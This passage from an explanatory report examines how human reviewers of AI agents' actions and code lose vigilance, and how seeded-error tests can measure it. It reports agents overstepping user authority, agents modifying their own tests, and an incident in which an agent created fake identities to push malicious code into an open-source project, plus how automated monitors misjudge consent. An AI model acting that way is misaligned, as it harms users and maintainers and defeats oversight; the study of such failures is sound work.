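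Some states also require evidence about results. Colorado's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires periodic accuracy audits, and Maryland now makes insurers report their adverse decisions every quarter. Quarterly counts can reveal a sudden increase in denials, but an accuracy audit could reveal more if the auditors read the full medical record and report separately on each question the reviewer should have answered.

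## Recognising it in code review and agent approvals

Software developers increasingly work with AI coding agents, which write and change software from plain-language instructions and run commands on the developer's computer. Overseeing an agent involves two jobs. While the agent works, it stops to ask for permission before certain steps, such as deleting files or sending data over the internet, and someone has to approve or refuse. Once it has finished, someone reviews the new code, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on, accept or reject.

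Reviewing code carefully doesn't make up for approving an agent's commands carelessly, or the reverse. A command that copies passwords to an outside server may leave no trace in the finished code, and a series of harmless commands can produce code that miscalculates every invoice.

Many developers carefully review the code an agent writes but not all the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the less careful reviewers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions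 this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and some may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

### The permission-prompt experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how people respond to permission prompts. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

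Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can approve or block an agent's actions. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both allowed.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
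| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six more commands and raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw far fewer prompts might do better, because the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

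Approval fatigue may well explain much of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the fastest clickers got through the most prompts, the later group would have included more of them. Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work.

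The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files or customers were at risk. But a developer at work doesn't usually have an evaluator watching. Anthropic was also justifying a product change it had already decided to make, and a low score for human reviewers supported its case. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result, but the human figure may not be typical of developers protecting their own systems.

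Each tester had only one item, so the experiment also couldn't show whether a tester would stop one kind of danger and miss another. It is therefore evidence of rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show whether testers still made any particular check.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent overstepped its authority, a person had explicitly approved the action.

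Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. Developers who work on delicate systems may prefer manual approval, and mistakes in their sessions would tend to be more serious.

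### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is as ambiguous as the Spanish police's 95%, although Anthropic concludes that many users are clicking reflexively. It is especially hard to interpret if dangerous commands are rare. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who stops only 13.6% of the dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. On the same assumption, Claude Code's users reject about thirty prompts for every dangerous command, presumably because the agent was about to do something useless or unwanted.

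The rate also leaves out commands that users have chosen not to review. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because those approvals may reflect fatigue.

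Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can propose a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything Claude Code asks them to.

One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge, because it is in ordinary language and the developer can compare it with what they asked for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual permission prompt, a raw command on one line, gives them the least. Some agents therefore ask users to approve a plan instead of each step.

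Reading a command closely may not tell a developer what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. To find out what that code does, the developer would have to read the file, which might take minutes, and the next prompt could arrive soon afterwards.

Plans also arrive less often and before the agent has done any work, so users lose little by rejecting one. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Like the 97% figure, the 39% figure is not a catch rate, because nobody has established how many of the rejected plans were wrong or how many bad ones users accepted.

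Developers may be checking whether the agent is doing the task they had in mind. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

If that is the only check reviewers still make, a harmful command can pass it by looking relevant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer who checks only whether the command relates to old branches would approve it. This explanation fits the survey and the high rejection rate for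 plans, but the prompt experiment didn't test it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's response was to remove most of the prompts. In the version that its engineers describe, auto mode works roughly as follows:

1. Steps that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project.
2. For riskier steps, a fast filter decides whether to allow or block the action, and it leans towards blocking.
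3. If the filter blocks an action, a slower model reasons about it and may allow it after all.
4. The agent looks for a safer way to do anything that remains blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets manual prompts again.

The models that make these decisions see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but false explanation could lead them to approve something dangerous.

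An early version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the pull request's history. According to Anthropic, the check "finds approval-shaped evidence" but doesn't establish whether the consent covers the consequences.

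A hurried person might take a similar shortcut, because seeing that the user said something about the subject is quicker and easier than working out what they would have accepted. Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, but they can still rely on an easy sign that a criterion is met.

Commenting on the August results, software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on.

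Some users already divide their attention this way. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) describes one engineer who turns auto mode off for production systems and verifies each action by hand, and another who does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests on his behalf. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they may be more careful than most.

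Auto mode doesn't check code quality. It allows edits within the project because developers can inspect them later, so catching mistakes in the code is left to whoever reviews the finished change. Reviewers may also have more changes to check. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations produce about 25% more pull requests, although more productive developers may also have been quicker to adopt it.

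### More code than anyone can read

The growth in some teams is much larger. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews in which one practitioner said a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. Another said pull requests were piling up because agents wrote code faster than people could review it.

Suppose a colleague has five hours a week for review and can properly examine 300 lines an hour. If 300 lines arrive, the coverage ratio is 5, so there is plenty of time. If 15,000 arrive, a full review would take 50 hours and the ratio falls to 0.1. The reviewing speed is an assumption, but even someone five times as fast would have time for only half the code.

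One practitioner's experience doesn't show how common such growth is, but many developers recognise the problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produced. More than half also had difficulty with large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

### Passing tests as the surviving check

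A code reviewer may have to decide whether a change does what the customer needs, handles unusual cases, keeps data secure and will be easy for others to maintain. Most of these questions require someone to understand the code. An automated test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. When all the tests pass, the reviewer usually sees a green tick, which is as quick to check as an empty box on a loan form.

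For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Because agents' code was hard to review, some developers treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. If they still rejected changes that failed tests but no longer looked for problems that tests miss, their reviews would meet the definition of checklist collapse. A sample of 17 can't show how common this shortcut is.

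Running tests first makes sense because they can check thousands of cases in seconds, often more reliably than a person reading the code. But they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Suppose a company must answer complaints within thirty days, and an agent takes this to mean thirty working days. If the agent writes both the code and the test, the reviewer will see a passing test for the wrong deadline.

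Reviewers who relied on the outdated intelligence at Minab would have had the same problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that agents may even modify their own tests. Models trained to pass tests could make the problem worse.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a 163-line file written by AI that passed the automated checks and was approved by a developer. A later review using the paper's own method found two serious design flaws. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't be used to estimate how often such flaws get through.

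Most developers say they do more than look at test results. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed agents' code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests. If those answers are accurate, at most a minority check only that the tests pass.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers labelled some code as written by AI and tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed it. Developers looked at the labelled code for longer, but their reviews were no more thorough. Time spent on a review is therefore an unreliable measure of its quality, even when eye tracking shows exactly where the reviewer is looking.

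Reviewers can also use other easy cues, such as who submitted the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a project accepted a change. This could mean that reviewers trust familiar names instead of reading the code, or that experienced contributors submit better work.

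The evidence that reviewers rely on tidy style instead of checking the logic is even weaker. Developers have trouble with plausible-looking code, and in the earlier experiment, people overseeing an agent missed defects that had no visible symptoms. Both results are consistent with the claim, but neither shows that a reviewer accepted a change because it looked neat.

### How reviewers change over time

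Public projects keep records of their reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest, and combined the results.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
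|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a formal decision. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. The typical size of the AI-written changes stayed about the same.

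Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their work less (habituation). They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems will also approve more changes and write fewer comments. The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved, so it can't separate declining attention from better code.

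The time between submission and review also doesn't show how long someone spent examining a change. The median rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, but this includes time the pull request spent waiting in a queue. Someone who opened a change after 13 hours and approved it in ten seconds would be recorded as taking just over 13 hours.

However, a follow-up study of the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found that the comments people still wrote didn't become less specific or less likely to request something concrete. The overall variety of comments also stayed about the same. If most reviewers had kept only one shared check, such as whether the tests passed, their comments should have become more alike.

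This is some evidence against a widespread checklist collapse, but it doesn't rule out collapse in individual reviewers. If one reviewer checked only security and another only naming, the group's comments could still be varied. A reviewer who checks only that the tests passed might also leave no comments to study.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects:

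- 61% had no recorded review.
- 23% had reviews only from AI tools.
- 16% had visible participation by a person.

People can read a change and accept it without commenting, so what looks like a near-absence of human oversight may not be one. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects, they found visible human participation in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as asking it to fix something, compared with under 2% for human-written changes.

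*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted AI-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. For 40.1% of AI-written changes, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change; the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. The developer who started the agent knows what it was supposed to do, but may miss the same problems it did if the instructions were unclear.

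In the same data, though, the share of accepted AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the usual rate for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues see this as conflicting with the finding that reviewers become less strict. Both could be true, because a team that starts reviewing almost every change without adding reviewers has less time for each one.

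The evidence on discussion is just as mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests received slightly more comments than human-written ones, although projects accepted them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. More rounds might mean closer scrutiny or just more mistakes to correct. Agarwal and colleagues' finding on independent review also reversed depending on whether they counted the developer who had started the agent as an independent reviewer.

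None of these studies of project records counts the defects that reviewers missed, so they can't show whether reviewers have stopped applying a particular criterion.

### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

People do sometimes catch a harmful change under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in July during tests of AI agents' hacking abilities. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

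An outside student had warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). When the fake accounts disputed his warning, the student began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

One of the fake accounts claimed to have reviewed the change and supported it. A maintainer who had come to check only whether someone else had approved the code might have accepted the change. The student caught the problem by finding out what the code did, which is slower and harder.

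However, he was investigating one suspicious change, not working through a daily queue. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The institute found the attempt because its security team noticed unusual network traffic and then examined every run. Outside a monitored test, a malicious change that a maintainer accepts may go unnoticed for a long time, so we can't tell from the refusals that become public how often reviewers fail.

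## Testing whether reviewers still apply every criterion

Approval records don't show what reviewers missed, but a manager can find out by putting known mistakes, or seeded errors, into the queue and seeing which ones reviewers stop. The test has three steps:

1. List the criteria and, for each one, write errors that only that criterion would expose.
2. Mix these errors into the live queue without marking them.
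3. Report the catch rate for each criterion, never just the total.

The total can mislead because it depends on how many seeded errors test each criterion. Suppose 80 of 100 seeded loan applications have an empty box and the other 20 break one of the harder criteria. A reviewer who checks only for empty boxes scores 80%. A colleague who applies all five criteria and catches three-quarters of each kind of error scores 75%, so the collapsed review gets a higher total than the better one. With 20 seeds per criterion, the first reviewer would score 20% and the colleague would still score 75%.

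### Writing errors that test one criterion

For the bank, the seeds might look like this:

| Criterion | Seeded error | What has to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Form is complete | A required box is empty | Everything else |
| Income matches payslips | The form overstates the monthly income by a third | The loan is affordable even on the true income |
| Documents are genuine | A payslip names an employer that closed years ago | The pay on it matches the form |
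| Repayments are affordable | A bank statement shows a second large loan | The form is complete and the income correct |
| Grounds are lawful | The system's explanation gives the applicant's ethnicity as a reason for the interest rate | The applicant qualifies for the loan |

A test can easily include a second clue by accident. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, some of the wrong figures belonged to another company in the same brief, so the number appeared twice. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors but only 44–67% of the other kinds, probably because a duplicate can be noticed without checking a source.

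A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer found the seeded error. If the system doesn't record reasons for rejection, a manager can submit two versions of a file to different reviewers, one with the error and one without. Reviewers who apply the criterion will reject only the faulty version. The sound versions also help identify reviewers who get a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything.

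Some seeded errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, so a test that planted only wrong statements would not have revealed this weakness.

The answer key can also be wrong. The Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases among its real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a test sample that should have contained only cocaine. An analyst also reported methamphetamine, which was there because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

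Hundl and colleagues report that analysts performed satisfactorily on every test case they finished. Yet in one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both failed to notice that the box to request fingerprint processing was ticked. The case still passed because the laboratory judged drug cases by whether the analyst reported the expected substance. If the laboratory had reported results for each criterion, it would have recorded the overlooked fingerprint request as a miss.

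### How many seeds each criterion needs

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors under one criterion, the chance that she stops all *n* seeds is

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a reviewer misses 10% of seeds, her chance of stopping them all is 0.9<sup>28</sup> = 0.052 with 28 seeds and 0.9<sup>29</sup> = 0.047 with 29. A reviewer who misses 10% or more would stop all 29 less than one time in twenty, so if a reviewer does stop all 29, the manager can be 95% confident that her miss rate for that criterion is below 10%. Testing five criteria takes 5 × 29 = 145 seeds.

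For other miss rates, the number of seeds is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

or roughly 3/*m*, the same rule that gave the number of clean items needed to justify dropping a check. Supporting a miss rate below 5% takes 59 seeds per criterion, and below 1% takes 299. These figures apply to one criterion at a time. To be 95% confident about all five together, the manager needs 44 seeds for each, or 220 in total.

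A reviewer who overlooks only 1% of errors has a 23% chance of catching all 145 seeds, so one miss is a reason to continue the test rather than to discipline the reviewer. For the criterion where the miss occurred, 46 seeds with one miss support the same conclusion as 29 with none.

Showing that a criterion has collapsed takes far fewer seeds. A reviewer who still catches half of the unaffordable loans would miss five in a row only 3% of the time, so missing all five is good evidence that she catches fewer than half. Five seeds for each of the five criteria, or 25 in total, are therefore enough to look for a collapse. A manager could start with those and continue to 145 only if no criterion appears to have collapsed.

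Houston aims for test cases to make up 5% of its work. At that rate, a bank with 300 items a day could place 25 seeds in two days and 145 in about ten. Fully reviewing 145 seeds would also take 24 hours that reviewers could have spent on real applications.

All of this assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers treat the files containing them like any others. Airports have tested both assumptions on a large scale.

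### False bombs at airport security

Airports use a technology called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item to a few of them, typically 1–4%. If she notices something suspicious, she presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, she examines the X-ray again without the added item. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

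*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

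Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than on the projected images. A screener who detects 90% of the projections will therefore probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats. The projections are still useful for comparing screeners with each other or over time. But this evidence comes from one airport, and an earlier study by another team found a link between projection scores and covert test results in one data set but not in another.

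Buser and colleagues estimate that a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, takes about 100 projections per screener. That may be enough to compare groups. If a low score can lead to compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections. The bank's 29 seeds are meant for a simpler task, checking whether a miss rate is below a limit, and would be a poor basis for ranking its reviewers.

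The scores became less informative over the four years. At first 93 projections were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the end it took 189, because more screeners were scoring close to the maximum. The screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images, and we can't tell which from the data. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

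A screener's overall score can also hide a weakness in detecting one type of weapon. In one of the airport's two image libraries, about 65% of the images showed bombs and 15% showed knives. If the software showed each image equally often, a screener who caught everything except knives would still score about 85%. In the covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were roughly half those of finding a gun.

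### Seeds in AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI have not published a comparable test of their own reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose one. They work mostly at Apollo Research, which has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no such test of the people who review what those monitors flag. (Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment used paid testers.)

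They propose measuring the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. A company would need to break the results down by flaw type and by whether a monitor or a reviewer caught each one. Otherwise, a good monitor could hide the fact that the reviewers catch nothing.

Small review teams would also need a higher seeding rate. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records a week. If 5% of those were seeds, placing 29 seeds for one criterion would take 12 weeks, and placing 145 for five criteria would take more than a year.

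### When reviewers recognise the seeds

People who know they are being tested may work more carefully. *Blind testing in firearms*, another paper on forensic quality control, makes this argument against declared proficiency tests, in which analysts know which samples are the test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false matches and missed more true matches on hidden samples than on declared ones.

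Houston's analysts knew about the programme but not which cases belonged to it. By the end of 2018 they had completed 861 hidden cases and identified 51 of them, or about 6%. Among drug cases the share was 11%. The clues were often small:

- The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer.
- Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers.
- A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it.
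- Two analysts who sat near each other got almost identical results from the same drug sample.

The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a test case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain how they recognized the case, and the staff who prepare the cases use the answers to improve the next ones. After the complaint about handwriting, some of those staff began writing with the other hand. But the reward also made analysts more alert to possible tests, and an analyst who is looking for tests may not be working normally.

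At airports, recognisable seeds seem to distort the scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners a selection of real projections. In about one in six, the added item lay at an odd angle to the rest of the image, which made it easier to find. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without such images, instead of 11.7%.

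Simple backgrounds had a larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded projections onto uncluttered images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. Likewise, a bank that plants unaffordable loans only in short, tidy files will overestimate how often its reviewers catch them in long, messy ones.

Frequent seeding can also improve the review during the test, because it makes errors more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. If one application in a hundred is really unaffordable and the manager adds another three, reviewers face four times as many unaffordable applications and have more reason to check. A manager who wants to know how the review normally works should seed sparingly and withhold the results until the test is over. Airports give immediate feedback because they also want the projections to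 keep screeners motivated.

Most of these problems make reviewers look better than they are, so a low catch rate on fair seeds is strong evidence of a problem with the review. A high catch rate is weaker evidence that the review works.

### Keeping an approved seed from doing harm

If a reviewer misses a seeded loan, the bank will pay out the money unless something stops it. The safest seeds aren't real things. An airport's fake bomb is only an image on the screen, and the dangerous command in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment was only text.

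Forensic seeds have to be physical, so Houston's laboratory controls where the results go. Its DNA analysts compare unknown profiles with an internal database of staff and purchased samples, which keeps test profiles out of the national DNA database. For fingerprints, the laboratory registered volunteers in the local database under false names. It invents only property and other nonviolent crimes for these cases, because examiners search prints from such crimes only in the local database.

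The bank could keep a list of seeded applications in its payment system and block them after the reviewer has decided. The block must not depend on the reviewer or appear on the reviewer's screen. In code review, a similar block would have to keep a seeded flaw out of the product even if every reviewer approved it.

Military targeting is a much harder case, because a failed block could kill someone. An army could test analysts on old files in a separate system that cannot send orders to anyone. The analysts would know that no strike could follow, so the results would be weaker evidence of how they normally work, but the added safety justifies that limitation.

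Preparing safe and convincing seeds also takes staff. Hundl and colleagues suggest a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time people. Houston spent almost $29,000 on blood samples for its tests in 2018, though supplies for most other kinds of evidence cost little.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Seeds test only whether reviewers catch errors that someone thought of. Litvak doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A bank can't write a seed for a fraud it has never thought of, so its reviewers could catch every seed and still miss that fraud.

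Blind re-review covers part of this gap. A manager draws a random sample of approved items and gives them to a second reviewer, who has enough time to apply every criterion and doesn't see the first reviewer's decisions or notes. The manager can mix in some rejected items so that the second reviewer can't assume every item was approved. If the second reviewer finds a new kind of error, the manager can seed it in the next test.

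Houston re-examines some firearms cases in this way. The second examiner can normally see the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides them. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind verifications. They settled all eight by discussion, so the disagreements don't show how many of the original conclusions were wrong. But a disagreement rate of one in five is striking when every completed case in a seeded programme was satisfactory.

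Re-review also gives the number of errors that got through, which Naito found missing from institutions' own records. In the bank's original example, re-reviewing all 94 approved items would find at most one error for each of the four harder criteria, too few to prove a collapse.

To find five unaffordable loans by re-review, the manager would have to check about 470 approved files, which would take about 78 hours at ten minutes each. With seeds, the manager needs only five files. Re-review is a slow way to test one rare criterion, but it is a good way to find problems the seeds don't cover.

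The second reviewer can share the first one's habits. Lijo notes that an audit can create a false difference between two workflows if it detects one kind of defect better than another. At the bank, a hurried auditor who also checks only for empty boxes would find nothing wrong with the collapsed review. A manager can guard against this by giving the auditor a few seeds too.

A second review also won't help if both reviewers rely on the same bad evidence, such as the outdated intelligence at Minab. The auditor then needs a source that the first reviewer didn't use, such as a recent satellite image.

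### Inferring the criteria from past decisions

Another method, policy capturing, needs no planted errors, at least in principle. It comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model describes how people use cues they can observe to judge something they can't. A loan reviewer, for example, uses an applicant's income and debts to judge whether they will repay. Policy capturing uses statistics to estimate how much each cue affects her decisions.

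For the five criteria, an analyst could record a 1 for each one that a file fails and a 0 for each one that it meets, then fit the equation

log odds of rejection = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>

Each *b* measures how much failing that criterion raises the chance of rejection. If the estimate for affordability is precise and close to zero, unaffordable loans pass about as easily as affordable ones.

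The data are rarely good enough when reviewers approve nearly everything. At a 97% approval rate, 300 files contain nine rejections. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten rejections per feature, so five features would need 50 rejections and nearly 1,700 files. Even then, if all 50 rejected files had incomplete forms, the result for affordability would depend on the few unaffordable loans in the sample. Identifying those loans would require someone to review the files in full.

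Problems that often occur together are also hard to test separately. If people with unaffordable loans tend to leave boxes empty, the reviewer may reject many of them because of the empty boxes. An analyst can't tell which problem the reviewer responded to if few files have only one of the two.

Riz à Porta and colleagues faced a similar shortage when they studied why screeners miss threats. Airport screeners missed only 12% of projected items, so the researchers drew a quarter of their 600 images from the misses. In their model, the angle of the item and the objects covering it affected detection far more than an odd alignment did. However, they modelled how difficult images were for groups of screeners, not the rule that any one screener followed.

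The bank could solve the problem by varying files on purpose. It might create four versions of a complete application, with repayments taking 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% of the applicant's income, and change the names so that nobody recognises them. If reviewers approve all four equally often, affordability has no visible effect on their decisions. If approvals fall sharply between 35% and 50%, the bank learns roughly how high a share reviewers will accept, which a pass-or-fail seed wouldn't show. These files are seeds too, so the bank has to disguise and block them in the same way.

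### Cheaper signs of trouble

Most organisations already collect some figures on their reviewers or could easily do so. These figures are useful mainly for deciding where to run a proper test.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How to satisfy it without reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change that needs an explanation | Reject a few items at random |
| Time per item | Too little time for the required checks | Leave the file open and do something else |
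| Evidence opened | Documents that the reviewer never looked at | Open each document and close it unread |
| Rejection reasons | A criterion that no longer leads to rejections | Cite each criterion occasionally |

Review time and records of opened documents can prove that a reviewer skipped a check, but not that they did it. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a case can't have done ten minutes of work, and one who never opened the payslips can't have compared them with the form, unless the screen already showed the figures. But reviewers who know that the bank counts opened documents have a reason to click on all of them, whether or not they read them.

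Rejection reasons come closest to showing a collapse, because they can be sorted by criterion. Suppose a reviewer rejected 20 loans a month as unaffordable last year and rejects none now. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as an improvement in the AI system, so the manager should plant five unaffordable loans to test the reviewer.

Asking for more detailed reasons can make the review worse. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from company emissions reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. A bank that requires a written explanation for each rejection, but not for an approval, may therefore document its rejections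 better but catch fewer errors.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It suggests checking, among other signs, the quality of reviewers' overrides and how often they refer cases to someone else. Override quality would not expose the loan reviewer, because every form she sends back really is incomplete. Her referrals might reveal more if she used to pass on suspicious documents and has stopped.

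Another option is to record when each defect is found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for random samples of AI-generated work, noting whether people found a defect during review, between review and release, or after release. If a growing share of security flaws is found only after release, reviewers may have stopped looking for them. This method is harder to fake than an activity log, but it is slow and misses defects that nobody finds.

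Asking reviewers takes the least effort. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed that they read an agent's permission requests carefully, but nobody checked whether they did. One interviewee in the same study admitted, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

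## Redesigning the review so that hard criteria survive

If seeded errors show that reviewers have stopped applying a criterion, a reminder won't help much while the queue leaves them no time to apply it. In the five-criterion example, a full review takes 600 seconds, so one reviewer with 28,800 seconds can fully review only 48 of the 300 items that arrive. A manager can send the reviewer fewer items, reduce what she has to check on each one, or make the checks quicker. Each option has drawbacks, and some just move the collapse to another part of the review.

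### Sending people fewer items

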